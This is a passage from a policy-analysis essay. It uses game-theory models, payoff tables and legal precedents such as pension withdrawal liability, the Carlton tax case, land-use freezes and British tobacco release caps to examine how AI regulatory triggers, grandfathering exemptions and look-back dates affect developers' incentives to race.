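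In the July paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never start again. If the firms see each other stop immediately and trust each other to act rationally, they stop by a definite point. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse. Each firm has less to lose by continuing until it sees the other stop, so neither wants to stop first. Stopping becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

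Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can report on unreleased models. The White House accord calls for outside auditors, but Gan points out that it doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. An auditor who reports only to the company's board won't reassure its rivals.

### A deadline with and without an exemption

Neither Gan nor Fudenberg and Koh model an announced trigger law. The payoff table below applies their reasoning to one, using invented numbers. Two equal developers each decide whether to hold back or rush in the year before the law starts. The figures are expected profits in billions of dollars, allowing for the risk of disaster. In both versions of the law, the state takes 20% of the value of whatever the law covers. One version exempts anything released before the start date, and only a developer that rushes can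 release in time.

| What the developers do | No law | Law with an exemption | Law without an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 each | 40 each | 40 each |
| One rushes and the other holds back | 45 for the one that rushes, 25 for the other | 45 for the one that rushes, 20 for the other | 36 for the one that rushes, 20 for the other |
| Both rush | 30 each | 30 each | 24 each |

Without a law, a developer that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because its payoff is 50 rather than 45. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, for a payoff of 30 rather than 25. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, and the developers can stay at mutual restraint, the better one, if they trust each other.

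With the exemption, however, a developer that expects its rival to hold back earns 45 by rushing and only 40 by holding back. It also does better by rushing if its rival rushes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both rush and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 40 if both had waited for the law.

Without the exemption, the law takes a fifth of every payoff. Holding back together earns 40 and rushing alone earns 36, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium again. The developers earn less than they would without the law, but it gives them no added reason to race. The law doesn't help if they already distrust each other, because rushing is still the best response to a rival that rushes.

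The exemption can matter even when the law is not certain to pass. Restraint together is worth 50 without a law and rushing alone is worth 45, so restraint lasts until the expected loss passes 10%. If the law would take 20% and has a 40% chance of passing, the expected loss is 8% and the developers can still trust each other to hold back. If an announcement raises the chance to 60%, the expected loss rises to 12% and each has reason to rush.

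An exemption also lets developers win part of the prize sooner. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers copy whichever behaviour earns more, and those that ignore safety move faster but risk a setback. Careless developers take over when the main prize is close, unless the risk of a setback is very high. If the prize is far away, income earned along the way matters more and careful developers do better. A developer that must finish by January to be exempt is in a short race, even if the most valuable AI is still many years off.

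Han and colleagues also warn that regulation helps in the short race only at some levels of risk. If careless developers work 50% faster, safe development is better for everyone once the risk of a setback passes 33%, but developers choose it on their own only above 78%. Regulation helps between those two figures, makes developers as a group worse off below 33%, and changes nothing above 78%.

### Taking the winner's gains

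In the models, a law that takes part of the winner's profits makes winning less attractive, and so slows the race, only if it takes more from a developer when it wins than when it loses.

In Gan's model, every surviving developer keeps an ordinary business, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much. If a law takes two-thirds of the prize and leaves the ordinary businesses alone, racing developers put 8% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If the law instead takes half of everything, as Sanders's share tax would, the prize is still worth three times as much as an ordinary business. Each developer therefore gains proportionally as much from winning and races just as fast.

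Bova and colleagues study a voluntary version, the windfall clause, in which the winner promises part of its profits to good causes. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2, the leader chose a safety level of 25%. If the winner gives away half of its profits and the firms value the causes as highly as their own profits, the leader chooses 50%, because losing is less bad. If the firms place no value on the causes, the level stays at 25%. The owners of AI companies would probably value a public fund much less than their own shares, so this model gives little reason to expect Sanders's tax to make them race less hard.

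Fear of a future takeover could make developers race harder, because it acts like a higher interest rate, and the developers in Gan's model speed up when the rate rises. A 10% yearly risk of an unpaid takeover raises the hazard reduction that a racing developer requires to accept a month's delay from 8.3 to about 10.9 points. Gan finds that 10.6 points is enough to push capability research to its maximum, which shortens the period from 18 months to under 15 and raises the chance of catastrophe to 81%. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that impatient firms are less likely to hold back.

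This seems to contradict the finding that oil companies drilled less where ownership was insecure. The cases differ because drilling a well costs money, while Gan's developers already own their chips and pay nothing extra to move them into research. A developer that fears a takeover may therefore race with the chips it has while ordering fewer for later.

### A limit that starts later

Suppose a law will hold every developer to a safe pace from a fixed date, with no exemption for models released before then. The law still affects what developers do before that date, because it removes one of the threats they face and gives them a new reason for hope.

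In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm tempted to cheat can hold back because it expects its rival to race once it finds out. A limit on everyone removes that threat once it takes effect. If rivals take six months to discover a developer's progress and the law starts in January, a developer that speeds up in July won't be caught until the law already prevents its rivals from responding. If the law then freezes everyone where they stand, the developer also keeps its lead. Its rivals can foresee this and may speed up before July, so restraint could fail well before the law starts.

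A shared trigger can give developers hope that the race will soon be over. With the figures used above and a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms that pace themselves forever are worth about 16% more than two that race. So developers that expect the law to keep them at a safe pace have more to lose from a disaster before the law takes effect. They also no longer doubt that their rivals will stop, and that doubt is what keeps firms racing in *Racing to Ruin*.

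The threat matters more than the hope only when developers can keep their leads after the start date. A freeze that preserves everyone's position rewards a last-minute rush. If a law lets slower developers catch up before anyone moves ahead again, rushing is nearly worthless, though it could still cause an accident. The pause in the superintelligence ban is closer to a freeze.

### Developers that are behind

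A developer too far behind to finish before the deadline may give up on its next model and sell the one it has. In Gan's model, this makes the race safer. When two developers race instead of three, the share of computing power they put into capability research falls from 50% to 11%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53%.

A developer that is behind may take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that falling behind led to less safe development. The most dangerous developer may be one that can meet the deadline only by skipping its safety tests, because doing so earns it an exemption it would otherwise miss. The leader can usually meet the deadline without compromising safety.

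A freeze stops the leader from getting further ahead, but it also stops a developer that is behind from catching up. If customers are already moving to the leader, an early freeze at least limits the damage, so the trailing developer may support the law. If it is gaining on the leader, it has reason to oppose the law or to work faster before the law takes effect.

A threshold trigger that restrains only the leader lets the others catch up, and two models differ on whether that is good. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, cutting the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the winner's safety level to 12.5%, because the leader has less room to be careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader sometimes pauses until its rival has caught up, and then both hold back. This requires the firms to see and respond to each other's progress. If they can't, a closer race is probably more dangerous.

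### Rivals abroad

An American law wouldn't stop Chinese developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. What Chinese developers did after that would depend on whether they also feared a disaster.

Gan doesn't model foreign developers, but he calculates what happens when one of three developers cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule. The other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the improvement from a rule that binds all three. An American law that covered most of the leading developers would probably reduce the risk by more than this, but by less than the common rule.

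American developers could also hurry before a trigger because they fear being overtaken and think a bigger lead will last longer. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a national version of this argument, in which a country should loosen its rules and secure its lead before norms or treaties can erode it. He rejects it because the lead doesn't last. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If that is right, developers who rushed before an American freeze would gain only a few months on foreign rivals.

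A rush in the United States could also spread abroad. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma between countries, but argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Chinese officials can't easily tell whether American companies are hurrying to beat a domestic law or to beat China. They might respond by funding a faster programme, which would continue after the American law took effect.

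Foreign competition also makes a trigger law less likely to pass, because its opponents can say it would hand the lead to China. If developers expect that argument to succeed, they have less reason to hurry to get ahead of the law, but they also won't hold back for a limit they don't expect to arrive.

### Worse or calmer

The best argument that announced triggers worsen the race is that a small reward for one developer can change how all of them behave. In the payoff table, the exemption gives a developer only $5 billion more for rushing than for holding back. But once that developer rushes, a rival that holds back earns $10 billion less than one that follows. A developer with no interest in the exemption might therefore rush just to keep up. The argument holds only if finishing early brings something the law won't take away, either a formal exemption or a lead that a freeze preserves, and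 if developers can go faster, even if only by moving computing power from safety research to the next release.

The best argument that triggers calm the race is that developers already want to slow down together and lack only a way to trust each other. "Pacing the Frontier", signed by employees and executives, describes their position in roughly these terms. A law can make each developer confident that its rivals will stop, which a voluntary pledge can't do in Gan's model because every developer gains by breaking it. This argument assumes that the law will bind all the serious rivals equally and give no credit for what they did beforehand. Developers must also believe this during the announcement period, when a bill may have little chance of passing and lawmakers can still add an exemption to win votes.

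## How to write a trigger that does not reward haste

In the payoff table above, an exemption for early releases gave two patient developers a reason to rush, so the simplest remedy is to omit it. In the formula for a single firm, the firm gains by rushing when s, the share of a project's value that an early finisher keeps, is larger than k, the share a late finisher keeps. It can also gain when moving early lowers q′, the chance that the law binds. Most drafting remedies reduce s, but few affect q′.

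### Taking away the exemption

The Kill Switch Act and Sanders's data-centre moratorium both have no grandfathering, which makes s equal to k. This hurts people who committed money before anyone proposed a law. A hospital might have to stop using a model it adopted three years earlier, although it was never trying to beat a deadline. Lawmakers can respond to such complaints by adding an exemption late in the debate, and a developer that expects them to will hurry anyway.

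A temporary exemption, like the one the EU's Article 111 gives general-purpose models, is a compromise. Suppose the $100 billion project earns its money evenly over five years, and an early finisher is exempt for only the first year. If the law takes effect, the early finisher keeps 60% of the value, while a late finisher keeps 50%. At a 20% chance of the law taking effect, finishing early is worth $2 billion before costs, down from $8 billion with the long exemption.

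A look-back date is more precise, because it protects projects that began before the date and lowers s to k for those that began later. Congress used one in a 1980 law on pension plans shared by several employers. When an employer left such a plan, the others had to cover the benefits it had promised but not funded. Congress wanted to charge employers for leaving, but a long debate would have given them time to leave before the charge applied. An earlier pension law had already shown the danger of a known date. Much of it took effect on 1 January 1976. The Nachman Corporation ended a plan the day before, when the fund could pay only about 35% of the benefits workers had earned, according to Justia's summary of the resulting case.

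The federal pension insurer sent Congress its proposals on 27 February 1979. The government's lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court that every bill and committee report from then on had a retroactive date. The early bills used 27 February 1979. The Senate later moved the date to 29 April 1980, and the president signed the law that September, so it applied to about five months before signing. R.A. Gray, an Oregon building firm, left its pension plan on 1 June 1980 and was billed $201,359. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. R.A. Gray & Co.* (1984), the Court unanimously upheld the charge because Congress had good reason to stop employers from leaving while it debated.

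The history also shows two weaknesses of look-back dates. First, Congress moved the date later, which spared employers who had left in the previous 14 months. A developer that sees a one-in-four chance of a similar change, and would then get the long exemption, still expects to gain $2 billion from haste. Second, the threat of a charge didn't stop Gray, which announced its departure in February 1980, while the bills before Congress still had the earlier date. We can't tell from the court record how many employers the threat did stop.

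A look-back date for AI would also need an event whose date officials can verify. They can easily date a public release or the start of construction. But training runs start in private, and a developer could claim that an old experiment was the beginning of its new model.

### How far back US law can reach

American courts generally allow economic laws to apply retroactively if this is a rational way to achieve a legitimate purpose. The leading tax case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Carlton* (1994). In October 1986, Congress created an estate-tax deduction for shares sold to employee-ownership plans. It did not require the deceased to have owned the shares. That December, an executor, Jerry Carlton, bought 1.5 million shares in the telephone company MCI and sold them to its employee plan two days later. He lost $631,000 on the shares but cut the estate's tax by $2.5 million.

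The tax authority announced a narrower reading in January 1987, and in February members of Congress introduced bills to correct the law. Congress passed the correction in December and applied it from October 1986. Carlton lost the deduction, even though he had apparently read the original law correctly and acted before any announcement. The Court stressed that Congress had moved promptly and had made the correction retroactive by only slightly more than a year.

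Courts haven't settled whether Congress could reach back much further. The Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Federal Tax Legislation and Due Process* (2026) says it is unclear whether a long period can by itself make a tax unconstitutional. A federal appeals court upheld a 2017 tax that covered about 30 years of foreign profits, and the Supreme Court didn't rule on that question. Taxpayers may have a stronger case against a wholly new tax. In the 1920s the Court struck down the retroactive use of the first gift tax, although it has since limited those decisions.

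Sanders's share tax would be wholly new. Companies would owe it only after enactment, so its defenders could argue that earlier receipts only determine who owes the tax. The companies' owners would probably argue that the state was taking their property and that the Constitution requires it to compensate them. Employers made that argument against the 1980 pension law and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (1986), partly because they had enough notice. That decision is a weak guide here because a demand for half of a company's shares is a much heavier burden than a pension debt.

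Criminal penalties are different, because the Constitution bars Congress from punishing conduct that was legal when it happened. The prison terms in the superintelligence ban could apply to someone who kept developing a banned system after enactment, but not to someone who only trained it before then.

### Less time, or less to do with it

A short announcement period leaves s and k unchanged, but fewer projects can be finished before the deadline, and C, the cost of speeding up, rises for those that still can. In the earlier example, a developer with eight months' notice could finish models in time that were due up to three months after the deadline. At that pace of 11 months' work in eight, one month's notice would be enough only for models due within about 11 days after the deadline. The American chip rules used short notice for this reason, but Congress can't easily do the same.

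Britain instead limits what tobacco companies can do before an expected duty rise. The companies expect the duty to rise at each year's Budget, so they want to release as much stock as possible at the old rate. According to the explanatory note *Section 56* (2015), officials can cap these releases for up to three months before the Budget. The cap can't be lower than 80% of the company's average daily releases over an earlier year. Companies had obeyed previous caps but still released a lot of stock in March, just before the Budget, so the 2015 law added monthly limits and fines.

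Suppose a company normally releases 100 million cigarettes a month. The cap could be as low as 240 million over three months, and the limit for any one month could be as low as 30% of that, or 72 million. Without the monthly limit, the company could release its whole three-month allowance in March. The tax authority's *Excise Notice 85c*, updated in August 2024, still imposes such limits.

A cap on new computing contracts or large training runs could work the same way while a bill was pending, but it would need a sensible baseline. Tobacco sales are fairly steady, whereas Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year. A cap at 80% of last year's average would force a company growing that fast to shrink drastically. Firms can also inflate a baseline if they learn of the cap in time. The British government gives 150 days' notice where it can, and the baseline year ends two months before the cap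 starts, so firms can have about three months to inflate it. The Acid Rain Program avoided this problem by using fuel data from before anyone proposed the law.

Congress would also have to pass the cap before the main law, and developers could rush to act before the cap passed. Britain avoids this because its officials already have the power to impose a cap.

### A standstill while officials write the rules

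Local governments often freeze building while they write a new land-use plan. The agency that regulates land around Lake Tahoe did this for 32 months in the early 1980s. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that such a freeze doesn't automatically entitle owners to compensation. The Court reasoned that if communities had to give up freezes, owners would hurry to build before a plan was ready.

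In the formula, a freeze prevents anyone from finishing early and claiming s. It has to begin with little warning, or the rush will happen before it starts. The Lake Tahoe freeze exempted owners who already had a legal right to build, which would have rewarded anyone who saw it coming and got a permit in time.

Freezes can also last far longer than planned. One of the Tahoe freezes was meant to last 90 days. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented, counted almost six years in which the owners couldn't build, including a period when a court had blocked the new plan. Many states limit how long a freeze can last. California allows 45 days at first and two years in total, Colorado allows six months, and Michigan allows three years.

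The pause in Sanders's superintelligence ban has no time limit. Adding one would protect developers if the department were slow to write the rules, but it would also give them a reason to obstruct that work until time ran out. Developers gain from haste mainly because models already on sale can keep earning income during the pause. Lawmakers could reduce that gain by giving those models a fixed number of months to obtain a charter.

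### An early valuation date

If the state pays for its stake based on the company's value before the announcement, s falls for contracts that owners sign only to raise the price, but the reward for useful investment falls too. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion before the announcement. It then spends $10 billion on data centres and signs contracts, and its market value rises to $130 billion. The state still pays only $50 billion for a half-share, so the owners gain nothing on that half from the data centres or the contracts.

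The state could add half of the $10 billion the company spent, bringing the payment to $55 billion. The owners would then recover their costs on the state's half without profiting from inflated contracts. But the state would also repay half of any bad investment, so the owners might still spend too much. Officials would therefore have to approve large projects in advance.

### Thresholds that are harder to avoid

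A trigger is harder to avoid if it uses several measures and meeting any one of them is enough. The Kill Switch Act instead covers only companies that meet all of its tests, so a company can escape by failing just one, for example by keeping its best model for its own use. If any one test were enough, a developer would have to hold back on all of them and give up much more to avoid the law. But the law would also cover more companies that pose little danger, such as a large business selling many simple AI tools.

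Thresholds also need to change as training methods improve. The compute threshold in Sanders's ownership bill would change each year. Even at the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years.

However, each reduction in the threshold creates a new deadline. If existing models stay exempt, a developer whose model falls between this year's threshold and next year's will hurry to release it now. Applying the new threshold to every model in use removes that incentive, but then developers can't be sure a legal model will stay legal. If regulators adjust the threshold according to measured capability, developers also have a reason to make their models look weaker.

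### Four ways to slow AI development

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) offers four tentative options for slowing American developers. The options differ considerably in what a developer would gain by acting before they took effect.

The simplest measure is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that a company uses only internally. Officials could enforce it by requiring developers to use all their computing power to serve customers. A developer would gain a lot by finishing a model just before the pause, because it could sell that model while work on unfinished ones was stopped. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones, and the AI Futures Project warns that they might do much of this work early and stockpile the results. A pause therefore needs to start with almost no notice. The group thinks the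 government could impose one with little setup time.

Another option is to require developers to reserve minimum shares of their computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they must publish. The publication requirement discourages developers from using the safety share to improve their products, because rivals would benefit too. The rule doesn't exempt older models, but developers would still have a reason to train models and generate data early, because they could use all their computing power for this until the rule took effect.

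It also rewards growth. With 5% left for research on more capable models, a developer needs 14 chips serving customers for every chip it uses for that research. A company with twice as many chips and enough customers to use them could do twice as much research. Developers would therefore have a reason to sign computing deals and offer discounts before the rule began, which is the kind of entrenchment a trigger law should avoid encouraging. A gradual start would help, because developers would lose less on any single date. The AI Futures Project suggests beginning with a safety share of about 5% and raising it later.

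Under the age rule, developers could use a model for AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. The rule has no cut-off that permanently exempts a model, but it still rewards finishing sooner because the nine months start when training ends. If a developer finishes a model in January instead of March, it can use the model for research in October instead of December, which helps it build its next model sooner.

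That reward is smaller than an exemption, because rushing by a month lets a developer use a model at most a month earlier. A developer could try to increase the reward by declaring training finished and then making large "updates". The AI Futures Project also mentions a fixed limit on the capability of models used for research. This would remove the waiting period and the reason to start it early, but the group thinks a fixed limit would be feasible in a single country only if it were fairly high.

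The last option is to cap each company's assessed risk, for example at a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe. Outside assessors with access to the company would estimate the risk. A dangerous model would count against the cap however early the company had built it, so s is close to k. Rushing could leave the company over the cap on the first day.

But some of the danger comes from training a more capable model, not just from operating it, so a developer that trains its model before the cap begins avoids having that risk counted under the cap. Assessing risk also requires judgment. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and warns that a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. The cap rewards haste the least of the four options, but only if the assessors are competent and independent.

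### A limit on risk or a limit on delay

A regulator might want to promise the public a limit on risk and developers a limit on delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when both promises are possible. The answer depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured.

The critical period in Gan's scenario, the same as in his racing model, takes 18 months at full speed. The regulator allows up to 12 months of delay, the time a foreign rival would need to catch up, so the limit is 30 months. Without any safety research, the final model's monthly danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes about 17 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the task takes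 longer than 30 months, and no rule can meet both the danger ceiling and the delay limit.

Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of his assumed level. The developer spends a year on safety research alone and then resumes normal development. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so normal development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At the 69% level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months. Gan leaves open whether another plan could work between 57% and 69%.

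A regulator that can't keep both promises can keep the risk ceiling, but the delay then grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as expected, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If the regulator fixes the shares of computing power instead, development finishes in month 30 however well safety research goes, but the risk varies. If the research achieves nothing, fixed shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer operating dangerous models.

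Gan assumes that developers follow the rules and doesn't study what they do before the rules begin. But the choice of promise affects k. Suppose a year's delay would cost the developer 15% of its project's value. If delay is the law's only burden, a firm promise of no more than a year keeps k at 0.85 or higher. With s at 0.9 and a 20% chance of the law, haste is then worth only $1 billion before costs, compared with $8 billion when k is 0.5. A risk ceiling doesn't limit the delay, which could last for years, so any exemption for early models will be very valuable.

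### What surprise and retroactivity cost

People are less willing to rely on the law after a retroactive change. In the Carlton case, Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that the law was constitutional but called it harsh, because Congress had invited people to spend money and then withdrawn the reward. If Congress offered an exemption for safe models and later cancelled it for companies that had already paid for the safety work, AI developers might likewise be less willing to believe its next promise, including a promise not to punish firms that wait.

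Short notice also makes it harder to prepare. When HMRC, the British tax authority, asked companies about 60 days' notice of the tobacco limits, they said it would disrupt their business and leave too little time to plan. Hospitals and banks would probably need at least as long to replace an AI model. Regulators need time too, because a pause that begins before they have hired inspectors depends largely on developers' honesty.

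Investment may fall even if no law passes. Suppose a surprise measure in one industry leads investors in another to raise their estimate of the yearly takeover risk from 2% to 5%. At an interest rate of 10%, a business that earns $1 billion a year forever falls in value from $8.3 billion to $6.7 billion. A look-back date has a similar effect while a bill is pending, because a developer that starts a project after the date risks losing its exemption. If the bill is pending for two years and then fails, useful projects may have been delayed for nothing.

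### The case for announcing early anyway

Announcing a trigger early gives regulators time to learn how to do their job. The AI Futures Project recommends trying moderate limits now so the government can find out which rules work before it needs strict ones. It also suggests agreeing in advance on which auditors would enter each company and what they could see. A sudden law would leave no time for this preparation, which should make mistakes less likely and compliance cheaper.

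A look-back date is also easier to defend if developers have been warned about it. In the Gray case, the employers had ample warning because every proposal had included a retroactive date. Congress could put a look-back date in the first version of an AI bill and then debate the details for months. Developers would have less reason to rush, since they would know that new projects might not be exempt. Courts would also have less reason to think the law unfair. The date has to be in the first version because, if lawmakers add it a year later, they will either miss the projects rushed in the meantime or have to cover a period before they gave any warning.

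An early announcement can also redirect investment that takes many years to pay off, as it did in the climate simulations, where investors withdrew from coal power. A developer with enough notice might design a data centre so that inspectors can check how the company uses its chips, which would be cheaper than rebuilding it later.

### When growth can stop the law

A company that grows until a ban would be too unpopular to pass or enforce doesn't need an exemption. In the earlier example with no grandfathering, halving the chance that the law binds was still worth $5 billion to the developer. Look-back dates and early valuation dates don't remove that gain, because they matter only if the law passes and officials enforce it. Adjustable thresholds don't help either if officials are afraid to lower them.

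Ending grandfathering could even make this strategy more effective. Hospitals, banks and other users have little reason to oppose a law that exempts the models they already use, but they would have a reason to side with the developer if the law could shut those models off.

A quick standstill gives a company less time to grow only if it limits sales as well as training, because a company that has paused training can still sign customers. Reducing what customers would lose when the trigger takes effect may work better. Customers have less to fear from a rule that restricts research but lets existing services keep running. They also have less to fear if essential services must keep a second supplier ready, unless officials want to stop every developer at once.
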